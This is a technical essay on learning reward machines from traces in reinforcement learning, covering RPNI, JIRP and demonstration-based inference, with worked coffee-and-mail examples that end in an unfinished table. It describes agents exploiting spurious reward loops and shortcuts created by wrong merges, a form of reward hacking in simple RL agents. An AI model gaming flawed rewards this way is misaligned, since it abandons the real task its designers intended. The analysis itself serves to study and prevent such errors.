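2. Turn the environment into an automaton that accepts exactly the event sequences that can occur. This may take up to 2^|M| states, because several environment states can be compatible with the same events.
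3. Combine the environment's automaton with each of the other two. The results have at most 2^|M| · (|A|+1) states each, since JIRP always infers a smallest machine and so never exceeds |A| states.
4. Two automata that differ at all must differ on a sequence shorter than the sum of their sizes, which gives the bound.

Xu and colleagues used much shorter episodes, with 100 steps for a driving task, 400 for a Minecraft-like world and 1,000 for the office. The office grid has 9 × 12 cells. If each cell counts as one environment state, the bound for a three-state machine is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. Their agents still reached optimal behaviour, so these tasks can be learned with episodes far shorter than the bound.

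The guarantee covers only event sequences that can occur in the environment. In the driving task, JIRP inferred a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence the car could produce. If an environment always ends at the payment, a machine with a loop after the payment counts as correct because no sequence can go past the payment. The same machine is wrong in an environment that continues.

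### Exploration that repeats the first success

Long episodes make the missing histories possible, but the agent still has to produce them. Xu and colleagues' proof relies on an agent that usually takes the action it currently rates best and, with probability ε, takes a random one. Every possible history then has a positive probability and will appear eventually.

The agent can take a long time to produce these histories. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the probability that it takes a particular action it rates poorly may be only 0.025. If a history requires five such actions in a row, its probability can be as low as 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million attempts. For comparison, each of Gaon and Brafman's robot experiments lasted 25 million steps.

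Learning makes this worse, as Gaon and Brafman describe for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action brings. Once the agent has earned a reward, the algorithm raises its estimates for the actions along that path, so the agent tends to repeat the path and earn the reward again. This helps the agent, because the reward depends on the whole path, but it leaves the automaton learner without other histories to learn from. In the coffee task, the records would come to be mostly copies of (c, o; 0, 1).

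Randomness in the environment can help by pushing the agent off its path. In the robot experiments, a move goes in the intended direction only 60% of the time. But an accidental detour may make the reward impossible to get for the rest of the episode, and the agent may try to return to its old path.

Algorithms built for thorough exploration can also miss these histories. R-max treats every action that has not been tried often enough in a given state as leading to the highest possible reward, so the agent tries them all. Gaon and Brafman point out that this makes the agent explore state-action pairs, while an automaton learner needs different sequences. An agent could try every action on every square without ever completing the sequence of visiting the office, fetching coffee and returning after a delivery. Gaon and Brafman therefore delayed R-max's reward estimates until it had made repeated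 observations, and added random actions.

These changes did not completely solve the problem. In a robot task with two separate history-dependent rewards, Q-learning combined with EDSM settled on a policy that earned only one of them. Gaon and Brafman suspect that finding one reward biases the search against others.

### Shortened and discarded traces

Even if the agent produces histories that would prevent the merge, they may not reach the merging algorithm. Gaon and Brafman found that long traces led to automata with too many states, so they gradually reduced the permitted trace length towards that of the shortest rewarded trace. If an automaton still had more than 20 states, they halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and tried again, up to 20 times.

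In the coffee task, the shortest rewarded trace has two events. Cutting the six traces to this length leaves (o; 0), (c, c; 0, 0) and (c, o; 0, 1), none of which shows what happens after the reward. RPNI then returns a two-state machine that rewards every repetition of coffee then office. RPNI also merges cc into the root, so a second coffee pickup cancels the first. The full traces contained enough evidence to avoid both mistakes.

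Gaon and Brafman also kept at most 1,000 unrewarded traces and discarded the oldest first, because unrewarded traces accumulate quickly when every prefix that has not yet earned the reward counts as one. But unrewarded traces are the ones that block merges, and the oldest come from the period of most varied exploration, since the probability of a random action fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during training. The limit therefore probably removes some of the most informative traces and keeps many that resemble one another.

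### Demonstrations of success

People who demonstrate a task usually show how to do it properly. Someone demonstrating coffee delivery has little reason to walk to the office empty-handed or to deliver a second cup that earns no reward. Of the six coffee traces, only (c, c, o; 0, 0, 1) ends in success, and even that one contains an unnecessary step. From this trace alone, RPNI again ends with a single state.

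Records of failure can also be hard to define. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) presents a method for modelling cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It runs RPNI only on executions that occurred, because the available requirements do not specify precisely which behaviour is invalid. Merging may add behaviour that never occurred, so the method compares its results with the prefix tree. The recorded executions include the system's state after every step, so they can still block some merges, whereas a set of efficient coffee deliveries cannot.

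A learner can get more information from demonstrations by using the expert's actions as well as the rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer reward machines without observing any rewards. They assume an expert that maximises reward while keeping its actions as random as possible, so it takes each available action at least occasionally. If this expert behaves differently in the same place after two different event histories, the histories must lead to different machine states. A solver then looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each such pair lead to different states.

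They prove that histories of a limited length are sufficient. Let |S| be the number of environment states and u_max an upper limit on the number of machine states. If the learner knows how the expert acts after every possible history of up to

|S| · u_max² steps,

the algorithm returns a machine that leads to the same expert behaviour as the true one. The proof runs the true machine, the inferred machine and the environment side by side. Together they have at most |S| · u_max² combined states, so a longer history must pass through some combined state twice. Cutting out the part in between gives a shorter history that ends in the same place and the same two machine states. Any disagreement after a long history therefore also appears after a short one.

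This argument also gives a tighter bound for JIRP. If the inferred machine predicts a wrong reward somewhere, the agent can reach such an error within |M| · |A|² steps, because it never needs to repeat a combined state on the way. For 10 environment states and 3 machine states, the bound is 90 steps instead of 8,191. For the 9 × 12 office grid and a three-state machine, it is 972, slightly less than the 1,000 steps Xu and colleagues used. The required episode length is therefore modest, and the harder part is getting the agent to take the right path within it.

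In practice, even shorter histories can be enough. Shehab and colleagues tested a patrol task with four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, for which the theorem requires histories of 256 steps. Histories of 6 steps were enough to identify the true machine, apart from the names of its states. A version with hallways between the rooms needed histories of 9 steps because the agent takes longer to reach each stage.

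The theorem guarantees the right behaviour but not the right rewards. In one block-stacking task, the expert earns 1 at every step after finishing the stack in the correct order, and 0 forever if it passes through a forbidden arrangement. In both situations its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. Because its behaviour looks the same in both, the algorithm returned a machine with three states instead of the true four. When allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the same histories.

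In the coffee task, the expert's behaviour would separate the two stages that are hardest to distinguish by reward. Before the first coffee, the expert tends to head for the coffee machine. After the delivery, it has nothing left to earn and moves at random. If the demonstration continues past the delivery, a learner could see this difference immediately, whereas the rewards differ only after another coffee pickup and office visit.

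Real demonstrations also give only an estimate of how the expert acts. For a simulated robot arm that had to reach three coloured targets in order, Shehab and colleagues used a million recorded trajectories and still found two machines that fitted equally well. Removing the errors from the estimated differences did not rule out either machine, so the data lacked the histories needed to tell them apart.

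In a second paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop the assumption that the learner can observe events. The learner sees only environment states, so it must also work out which places count as "coffee" or "office". They prove that the same history length, |S| · u_max², is sufficient, meaning that longer histories rule out no more machines.

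However, the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In the patrol task, histories of up to 9 steps produced about 414 million pairs that the machine had to keep apart, and storing them took almost 25 GB. Most of these pairs were unnecessary. Shehab and colleagues started with histories of 6 steps, which left 1,152 possible machines, and then added pairs of longer histories that split these machines most evenly. With about 292,000 pairs in total, they had found the true machine in 96.6% of trials by a length of 13. When they chose the additional pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

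### Scarce data can also produce too many states

Missing evidence usually allows too many merges, but it can also lead to too few. Wu and colleagues tested their method on a 25×25 grid where some passages open only after certain earlier events. Their full method first infers a separate machine that tracks the passages, then adds its state to what the agent observes. The reward machine then needs only 2 states, and the method found that number with either 1,000 or 10,000 traces.

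Without this additional information, the reward machine had 15 states when inferred from 10,000 traces and 218 when inferred from 1,000. Some of the extra states are not due to scarce traces, because a reward machine without this information also has to account for the passages. But the increase from 15 to 218 came from using fewer traces. Inference also took about seven and a half hours, compared with seven minutes for the full method on the same traces.

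A likely explanation is that an early wrong merge can block later correct ones. The coffee task shows how this works. Take these four traces:

- (o; 0)
- (c, c, o; 0, 0, 1)
- (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0)
- (c, o, o, c, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

RPNI correctly makes c and co red. It then wrongly merges coc into the root, since no trace contains a second coffee pickup after coc that could prevent the merge. A coffee pickup from "already paid" now leads back to "no coffee".

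RPNI next considers coo, which belongs to "already paid". Merging it with co is correct, but folding then applies the wrong transition to the fourth trace. The first coffee pickup after coo leads to "no coffee" and the second to "has coffee", where an office visit should earn 1. The trace recorded 0, so RPNI undoes the merge. It also fails to merge coo with the root or c, so coo turns red.

The finished machine has four states for a task with three stages, and it still contains a reward cycle. Fetching coffee, delivering it and fetching another coffee leads back to the start with a reward of 1. The trace (c, o, c, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) would have prevented both the extra state and the cycle, but again it continues past the reward.

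Another reason the k-tails algorithm can produce too many states is that it treats a missing future as a difference. When Giantamidis and Tripakis ran it on a characteristic sample for their four-state machine, it returned eight states for every k above 0, because a state at the end of a trace could never match one in the middle.

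## When the loop or shortcut is worth taking

A reward cycle in a machine leads an agent to go round it only if the environment lets the agent repeat the events and another round is worth more than anything else the agent could do with the time. The calculations below were done by hand on invented tasks. They assume that the agent receives the learned machine's rewards, although an environment may keep giving its own instead.

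### The product of environment and machine

The product of the environment and the machine is the decision problem whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state.

- An action takes the environment from s to s′ with the same probability as before.
- If event e occurs on the way, the pair moves to (s′, δ(u, e)) and the agent receives ρ(u, e).
- If no event occurs, u stays the same and the reward is 0.

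Toro Icarte et al. and Xu et al. both show that any behaviour earns the same expected reward in the product as in the original task. A well-trained agent's behaviour therefore depends on closed paths in the product, and a closed path in the machine may have no counterpart in the product.

Suppose a reward machine has a self-loop that gives a reward of 1 for every "door opened" event, because the records it was learned from end at the first opening. If the door stays open, the event happens once and the agent receives 1, as it should. If the agent can close the door, it can collect unlimited reward by opening and closing it repeatedly. Similarly, a loop that rewards each fruit picked stops giving reward when no fruit is left, because the environment's state includes which fruits remain.

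A cycle that an agent can complete enough times in a row must be repeatable without end. An agent that completes a cycle n times in a row visits the cycle's starting point n + 1 times. If n is at least the number of environment states, at least two of those visits must occur in the same environment state. The path between them is a closed path in the product, so the agent can take it again, though it may need some luck if the environment has chance events.

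In an office with only one cup of coffee, an agent can exploit some of the wrong machines inferred for the coffee task but not others. The machine inferred from (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0) returns to the start after each delivery, so the agent needs a fresh cup for every reward. With one cup, this machine gives the correct reward in every possible episode. The machine inferred after adding (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) rewards every office visit once the agent has coffee, so one cup is enough to exploit it.

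In their work on demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues call this problem partial reachability, meaning that some of the reward machine's transitions never occur in a given environment. If somebody refills the coffee machine, the first of the two reward machines becomes exploitable even though its states have not changed.

Judging a loop by the machine alone can therefore greatly overstate its value. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a value for each machine state as if any event could happen at the next step, then use these values to give the agent extra rewards for progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, "has coffee" gets a value of 50.25 in the machine with the coffee-and-office loop, even if only one cup of coffee is available. The extra rewards do not change which behaviour is optimal, but the values are a poor guide to whether an agent would gain more reward by following the cycle.

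### The value of going round

Agents usually value a reward that comes t steps later at γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

Let a loop pay r every k steps. Counted from the first payment, its value is

V = r + γᵏr + γ²ᵏr + …

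Everything after the first payment is the same series one round later, so V = r + γᵏV, which gives

V = r / (1 − γᵏ).

The loop is worth 1/(1 − γᵏ) times the reward r from a single round. If a round contains several rewards, r is their sum, with each discounted to the start of the round.

| Steps per round | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.26 | 50.25 | 500.25 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 5.49 | 50.48 |
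| 200 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 5.51 |

At γ = 0.99, repeating a loop that requires a 20-step trip for fresh coffee is worth 5.49 deliveries. A loop that earns a reward for every office visit takes perhaps two steps, out of the door and back, and is worth about 50. At γ = 0.9, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their office experiments, repeating the 20-step loop adds only 14% to the value of the first delivery.

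In an episode of T steps without discounting, the agent can collect the reward r at most ⌊T/k⌋ times, the number of complete k-step rounds that fit. For k = 20 and T = 1,000, that is 50 times. With discounting, N rounds are worth r(1 − γᵏᴺ)/(1 − γᵏ), so five rounds in 100 steps at γ = 0.99 are worth 3.48r.

Whether the loop has positive value depends on the sum of its rewards. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which studies rewards for progress in visual agents, calls such a reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero around every closed cycle. It proves that a reward is loop-neutral only if the reward for each step equals the change in a single potential over that step, so losing progress subtracts exactly as much reward as regaining it adds.

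Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a "positive circuits" problem. Human trainers tend to give more praise than punishment, so an agent can often find a circuit with a positive total reward. At γ = 0.99, endlessly repeating a circuit that gives 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may exceed the value of reaching the goal. Without discounting, its value is infinite, so an optimal agent never finishes the task, however large the reward at the goal.

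Knox and Stone tested this with reward models learned from 19 people who had trained an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill. With episodes cut off after 400 steps, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. In a second task, on a small grid, 35 of 42 learned reward models contained a positive circuit.

### Coffee, then mail

A single merge can produce both a loop and a shortcut, and which one the agent takes then depends on the size of one reward. Suppose an agent starts in the office and has two jobs, delivering coffee (C) and then delivering mail (M). Delivering coffee earns a reward of 1, but only the first time. Delivering mail ends the episode and earns a reward of R if the coffee has already been delivered, or nothing if it hasn't. Each delivery is a round trip of 20 steps, and γ = 0.99.

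The only recorded trace is (C, M; 1, R), in which a coffee delivery gives a reward of 1 and a mail delivery then gives R. The start state and the state after the coffee delivery share no recorded event, so the algorithm merges them. Either trace, (M; 0) or (C, C; 1, 0), would have prevented the merge. In the merged machine, every coffee delivery gives a reward of 1, and delivering mail gives R at any time.

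Let g = 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, the discount for one round trip. If the agent delivers coffee n times and then the mail, the learned machine gives it

g + g² + … + gⁿ + gⁿ⁺¹R = g/(1 − g) + gⁿ⁺¹ · (R − 1/(1 − g)).

The first term on the right is the value of delivering coffee forever. The second term depends on how R compares with 1/(1 − g) = 5.49.

- If R is below 5.49, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent does best to put off the mail for ever.
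- If R is above 5.49, the second term is positive and largest at n = 0. The agent does best to deliver the mail at once and skip the coffee.

The discounted totals for R = 5 and R = 6 are:

| Behaviour | Learned machine, R = 5 | True task, R = 5 | Learned machine, R = 6 | True task, R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for ever | **4.49** | 0.82 | 4.49 | 0.82 |
| Mail only | 4.09 | 0 | **4.91** | 0 |
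| Coffee, then mail | 4.16 | **4.16** | 4.83 | **4.83** |

In the true task, one coffee followed by the mail is the best plan for every positive R. In the learned machine, all the plans tie at R = 5.49, and at every other positive R either the loop or the shortcut has a higher return. The plans' returns differ much less in the learned machine than in the true task. At R = 6, for example, the agent skips the coffee for a predicted gain of 0.08 and loses the entire true return of 4.83.

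Someone who watches the agent deliver coffee without end might try raising the reward for the mail. Nothing changes until R passes 5.49, and then the agent stops delivering coffee altogether. With γ = 0.999, the switch comes at about 50.5. The travel times matter as well. If coffee takes k steps and mail takes m, the break-even is

R = γᵏ⁻ᵐ / (1 − γᵏ),

so a 40-step mail trip raises it from 5.49 to 6.71.

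The merge also removes information that the agent needs for the correct plan. The agent stands in the same office, with the machine in the same state, both before and after it delivers the coffee. These two moments are the same pair in the product, so an agent that always takes the same action in a given pair cannot fetch coffee the first time and mail the second. This agent could not carry out the correct plan even if someone adjusted the rewards so that the plan scored highest.

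The environment can restore the missing information. If the office has only one cup of coffee, the environment's state after the delivery differs from its state before. The same happens if the mailroom opens only when the coffee has arrived. The best behaviour under the learned machine is then:

| Environment | R = 5 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail always available | Coffee for ever | Mail only |
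| One cup of coffee | Coffee, then mail | Mail only |
| Mailroom opens after the first coffee delivery | Coffee for ever | Coffee, then mail |

Having only one cup blocks the loop, and closing the mailroom blocks the shortcut. Each change restores the correct behaviour on one side of the break-even point, and together they restore it for every positive R. An agent may therefore perform well because of the layout of its office, even though it is still using the wrong machine.

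### Step costs and penalties

Designers often charge a small cost for every step so that the agent does not dawdle. Let the cost be x. An agent that delivers coffee for ever pays it for ever, while an agent that delivers the mail pays it for only 20 steps. This lowers the break-even to

R = 5.49 − 99x,

where 99 is γ/(1 − γ), the discounted number of steps in an endless episode. With x = 0.01, the break-even is 4.50. An agent that would have delivered coffee for ever at R = 5 now goes straight for the mail, so the cost has replaced the loop with the shortcut. Above x = 0.055, the agent would leave the loop even if the mail paid nothing.

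If the penalty per step is high enough, even an agent with the correct machine would deliver the mail first, because the penalties it avoids by ending the episode early outweigh both rewards. At R = 5, this happens once the penalty exceeds about 0.28 per step.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes both effects in agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the agent earns a fixed reward for each action that matches the expert's and nothing for any other. Just before the finish, it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one, collecting the reward every second step. If finishing earns a reward of 1, this loop is worth γ/(1 − γ²). That is at least 1 once γ reaches 0.618, and most agents use a much higher value.

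If all rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible, by whatever means. In one of Jena and colleagues' test tasks, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. The mail delivery task has the same structure. Agents with purely negative rewards settled on poor behaviour in the environments where an episode could end without success. Jena and colleagues propose using both positive and negative rewards. In their idealised case, the penalty for a wrong action is as large as the reward for a right one, and looping is then worse than finishing for every discount factor.

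A penalty reduces a loop's value only if the agent incurs it while going around the loop. If each coffee delivery carries a penalty of 0.3, a round yields a net reward of 0.7 and the break-even falls to 3.84. If the penalty is 1 or more, the loop has no value. A penalty for breaking decorations has no effect on a coffee loop that doesn't pass any.

Costs can also make looping worthwhile when there are no rewards. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that discounting can make an endless cycle optimal even when the agent can reach the goal. In their example, an agent moves along a line from position 0 to a goal at position 5, and a step from position x costs x + 1. The whole route costs 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a discounted cost of 10 and the route has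 one of 11.4, so the agent never leaves. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs 100, so the agent goes to the goal. Lowering γ is therefore not a general remedy, because it makes a loop of rewards less attractive but can make a loop of small costs more attractive.

### Episode limits and restarts

A time limit caps the number of rounds, but how the agent responds to the limit depends on whether it can observe the current time step. For example, suppose the limit is 100 steps, enough for five deliveries, and R = 5.

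If the agent can observe the remaining time, its best plan under the learned machine is to deliver coffee four times and bring the mail just before the end. In the true task this earns the full 1 + 5 without discounting, because the three extra coffees do no harm. With discounting, the delay reduces the return from 4.16 to 2.65. With the same machine and time limit but no clock, the agent must make the same choice each time it is in the office. Five coffees are then worth a total reward of 3.48, less than the R = 5 for the mail, so the agent skips the coffee and fails the true task completely.

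Another option is to let the agent count the rewards of later episodes, so that finishing an episode no longer ends the rewards it can collect. Knox and Stone tried this on their grid by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and treating everything as one continuing task. Few agents had succeeded at γ = 0.99 with separate episodes, but in the continuing version that discount factor had the highest rate of full success of all those tested.

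This would remove the coffee loop for most values of R, but it would make the shortcut more attractive. If a new episode starts immediately after each mail delivery, the agent compares 1 per round trip for coffee with R per round trip for mail. The break-even value of R falls from 5.49 to 1. For any larger R, the agent delivers mail repeatedly and never brings coffee. Georgiev and colleagues find a similar limit on goal bonuses in tasks that restart. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh the reward from cycles that avoid the goal, but a bonus that is too large can favour a shorter route with higher penalties, because the agent then collects the bonus more often.

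### Finding the loop

An optimal agent exploits any loop that yields enough reward, but a real agent first has to find it. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with an intended loop. A simulated robot with six joints receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for the force it uses, in episodes of 1,000 steps. A standard deep learning algorithm trained on the product did no better than random after 30 million steps. A spurious loop that required equally difficult movements would probably have gone unused too.

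On the same task, a method that uses the structure of the machine completed about nine laps per episode. After every step, it calculates the reward each state of the machine would have given for the event and learns from all these cases at once. An agent that visits the office without coffee therefore also learns what reward it would get for visiting with coffee. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* notes for a closely related method, the updates are equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on the product. They therefore lead towards the same optimal behaviour, and the extra experience helps the agent find rewarded loops sooner, whether or not those loops are an intended part of the task.

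Limited exploration can also keep an agent in a loop that is not worth taking. Knox and Stone compared an agent that updated its estimates for the whole grid with one that mostly updated places near its current position. The first agent took a median of 70 steps to reach the goal for the first time, and the second took 250. They suspect that nearby places looked better to the second agent because they had already yielded positive rewards, while the estimates for distant places were still at zero. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent with R = 6 could similarly keep delivering coffee because it has hardly ever tried the mail.

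A short test can also miss a loop that an agent takes a long time to find. In Knox and Stone's hill-driving experiment without discounting, the agents performed well at first, for a period that varied between reward models. Their performance then fell quickly to the worst possible level, although the reward model had not changed.

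## Whether the environment or the learned machine pays the reward

The calculations for coffee and mail assumed that the agent receives the learned machine's rewards. In many systems, the environment gives the rewards instead, and the machine only records what the agent has done. A spurious cycle in the machine then predicts rewards that the agent never receives.

There are three possible arrangements:

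- The environment gives every reward, and the machine only supplies the state that the agent tracks alongside its own observations. Going round a spurious cycle earns nothing, and the first attempt produces a counterexample.
- The environment gives the rewards, but the agent also learns from rewards that the machine predicts. It may pursue a reward that does not exist until the algorithm infers a better machine.
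- The machine replaces the environment's reward. Someone infers it from demonstrations or stored traces, freezes it and trains an agent on its output. Nothing the agent observes in training contradicts the cycle.

An agent that completes ten rounds of coffee and office receives a total reward of 1 if the environment gives the rewards, and 10 if they come from the frozen machine inferred from (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0).

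### Acting, comparing and relearning

JIRP, the method by Xu and colleagues, learns the machine and the agent's behaviour together. It keeps one table of action values for each machine state and repeats the following cycle.

1. Run an episode. The agent tracks the machine's state, usually takes the action with the highest value in the current table, and updates the tables as it goes.
2. Compare the rewards it observed with those the machine predicts for the same events.
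3. If they all agree, keep the machine and run another episode.
4. If any reward differs, store the trace as a counterexample.
5. Infer a new smallest machine that reproduces all stored counterexamples, reset the tables and continue.

This run, worked by hand, shows how the cycle handles loops in the coffee task. It starts from the traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0) and uses RPNI for step 5. After each relearning, the agent tries a loop with the highest predicted reward per event, and the trace ends at the first wrong prediction. Missing transitions lead to a state that always gives a reward of 0.

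| Trace added | Most profitable loop in the new machine | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | coffee, office | 1 every 2 events |
| (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) | office | 1 every event |
| (c, o, o; 0, 1, 0) | coffee, office, office | 1 every 3 events |
| (c, o, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | office, office | 1 every 2 events |
| (c, o, o, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) | coffee, coffee, office | 1 every 3 events |
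| (c, o, c, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | no reward cycle | – |
| (c, c, o; 0, 0, 1) | no reward cycle; the machine is correct | – |

The agent has to fail five times before the last reward cycle disappears, and the loops do not become steadily less attractive as it does. But each failure only wastes time, and the agent finds these errors quickly because it pursues the rewards that the machine wrongly predicts. The final error is harder to find because the machine predicts no reward for delivering coffee after a second pickup, although the task gives 1. The agent therefore has no incentive to test the prediction and discovers the mistake only through a random action.

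Until it is relearned, a wrong machine can still harm an agent that learns only from observed rewards. The machine treats the first delivery and all later ones as the same, but only the first earns anything. If the agent makes five deliveries per episode, its estimate of the reward for a delivery settles around 0.2, which is too low for the first and too high for the others.

### Why the cycle converges, and what RPNI changes

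Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough, the agent never stops exploring, and each inferred machine is as small as the counterexamples allow.

1. The true machine reproduces every counterexample, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one.
2. Each new machine reproduces the counterexamples that refuted all earlier ones, so JIRP never returns to a machine it has rejected.
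3. With finitely many reward values, only finitely many machines of this size exist. Relearning must therefore stop at some point.
4. If the last machine were wrong about a sequence that can occur, the agent would eventually record a counterexample and relearning would start again. The last machine is therefore right about every such sequence.

From then on, the agent is doing ordinary Q-learning on the product of environment and machine, and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy there.

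The experiments use a version of JIRP with three changes. It collects counterexamples over several episodes before relearning, and it carries action values over from states of the old machine to equivalent states of the new one. Both changes preserve the guarantee. The third change replaces the exact search with RPNI. Xu and colleagues say the guarantee then fails, although in practice the agent usually still reaches optimal behaviour.

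The problem appears in the first step of the proof, because RPNI can return a machine with more states than the true one, which removes the limit on the machine's size. The necessary episode length depends on that size, so a larger machine could make its first mistake only after the episode has ended.

The way JIRP stores traces may also hinder RPNI. RPNI needs a characteristic sample, but JIRP stores only traces that contradicted an earlier machine. If the current machine correctly predicts a trace that would block a wrong merge, JIRP discards that trace. RPNI may then make the merge when it builds the next machine, and the agent has to collect the evidence again.

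### Learning from predicted rewards

JIRP uses both observed rewards and rewards predicted by the machine. In step 1 it runs QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which updates the value tables of all machine states after every action. JIRP uses the observed reward to update the table for the machine's current state and, for every other state, the reward the machine would have given for the same event. The original QRM starts from a known machine and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* explains, uses predicted rewards for all states.

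These extra updates speed up learning if the machine is correct, but they can also preserve a false reward. Suppose the agent uses the two-state coffee machine and has already made its one rewarded delivery. It now visits the office three times, once with fresh coffee and twice without.

- On the visit with coffee, the machine is in "has coffee" and the agent observes 0. This lowers the value of delivering.
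- On the other two visits, the machine is in "no coffee". QRM also updates the table for "has coffee", where the machine predicts 1 for an office visit. This raises the value of delivering.

If this pattern continues, two thirds of the updates for a delivery use a reward of 1 and one third use 0. The estimated reward settles around 2/3, although another delivery would earn nothing. More generally, if a fraction q of the updates come from the wrong prediction, the false reward shrinks to about q times its original size. The agent cannot unlearn it completely while the machine stays the same.

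How long this lasts depends on how often JIRP relearns. In its basic version, it learns a new machine at the end of any episode that contains an unrewarded delivery. In the office experiments, JIRP relearned after every 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could have pursued a false reward for up to 30,000 steps after the first contradiction.

Gaon and Brafman use predicted rewards differently. In their version based on R-max, the agent plans with a model of the environment. Each time it learns a new automaton, it updates the model so that the relevant action earns the reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, which marks a rewarded history. This step needs no new samples if the automaton is correct. But a spurious loop through an accepting state puts a false reward in the model before the agent has ever tried to collect it.

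Their version based on Q-learning is less vulnerable to this problem. It gives a nonzero starting value to states that include an accepting automaton state, then replays the stored traces with their real rewards. Because the automaton already agrees with every stored trace, replay alone cannot reveal a spurious loop, but later episodes can. Both versions add new traces to the records and rerun the automaton learner after a set number of trials.

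Noise in the rewards makes contradictions harder to recognise. If the same events earn slightly different rewards each time, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce the records. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* tests JIRP on a mining task in which the price of ore varies, and JIRP times out while inferring larger and larger machines. Without the noise, JIRP does as well as the paper's own method.

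The proposed method accepts an observed reward if it lies within a known tolerance of the prediction. When it finds a contradiction, it first tries to adjust the predicted rewards and infers a new structure only if that fails. This can delay the removal of a loop. Suppose a first delivery earns between 0.4 and 1.6, later ones earn 0, and the tolerance is 0.6. If the agent has observed rewards of 1 and 0 for a delivery, the method can set the predicted reward to 0.5, which is within 0.6 of both. The loop remains, at half its original value. The method has to infer a new structure only when a first delivery earns more than 1.2, because no single prediction is then within 0.6 of both that reward and 0.

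### JIRP in three simulated worlds

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP with RPNI in three worlds, with ten independent runs in each.

| World | Tasks | Steps per episode | Relearning | JIRP reaches optimal behaviour within | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 100 | every 100 episodes | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office, 9 × 12 grid | 4 | 1,000 | every 30 episodes | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum in 200,000 steps |
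| Minecraft-like, 21 × 21 grid | 4 | 400 | every 30 episodes | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum in 600,000 steps |

In the driving world, a car must reach its destination while following the rules for priority roads. On an ordinary road, it must stop for exactly one time step at intersections. On a priority road, it must not stop. The office tasks include delivering coffee and delivering mail, and the Minecraft-like tasks are making a plank, a stick, a bow and a bridge. In the two grid worlds, the agent sometimes slips to a neighbouring cell.

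One comparison method was Q-learning with a list of the events that had already occurred. The other was hierarchical, with one part of the agent choosing the next event to aim for and another part working out how to reach it. The list cannot represent every stage of some tasks. In one office task, the agent must deliver coffee to the office, then fetch coffee again and take it to the front desk. Coffee and office are already on the list before the second pickup, so the list does not change when the agent picks up coffee again. Three other tasks also require the agent to repeat an event.

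The results therefore show that an agent benefits from a memory that can represent the task, but not how much wrong intermediate machines hinder learning. A comparison with an agent that had the true machine from the start would help measure this, but the experiments do not include one. Xu and colleagues report the final machines and the rewards over time, but not how many earlier machines had a reward cycle or how long the agents spent trying to use one.

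The reward curves would also be weak evidence about loops. They record rewards from the environment, so a spurious cycle can only slow an agent down, not inflate its score. A slow stretch could also come from a shortcut, an unnecessary state or ordinary exploration.

### Levers, stains and fruit

Gaon and Brafman compared their agents with ones that had the correct automaton from the start. They combined Q-learning and R-max with EDSM, which learns an automaton by merging states, and with L*, which learns one through queries. Some queries are about whether a particular sequence earns a reward, and the agent answers them by trying to carry out the sequence. Others are about whether the current automaton is correct, and the agent answers them by looking for a trace that contradicts it. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy with L*, provided that the underlying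 learning algorithm also converges and the agent keeps trying every action. They give no such proof for EDSM.

The first test used the set of levers with rewards for particular sequences of pulls. Each episode had 20 steps and each experiment had 4 million. Agents with the correct automaton behaved optimally by the first evaluation, at 100,000 steps. L* did much better than EDSM because the agent can easily carry out any sequence of pulls that L* queries. An agent without an automaton receives no reward because it settles on one lever and pulls it every time.

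The second test used the robot on a 5 × 5 grid with two stains, two fruits and a basket. Every move carried a penalty of 1, as did every impossible action, such as picking up a fruit where there was none. Moves went astray 40% of the time, and cleaning, picking up and putting down failed at the same rate. The results are averages over 11 runs.

One of the two fruit tasks gives a reward for every fruit, and the other gives a delayed reward for the first fruit only. This difference resembles a spurious cycle.

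| Learner | Every fruit | First fruit only |
|---|---|---|
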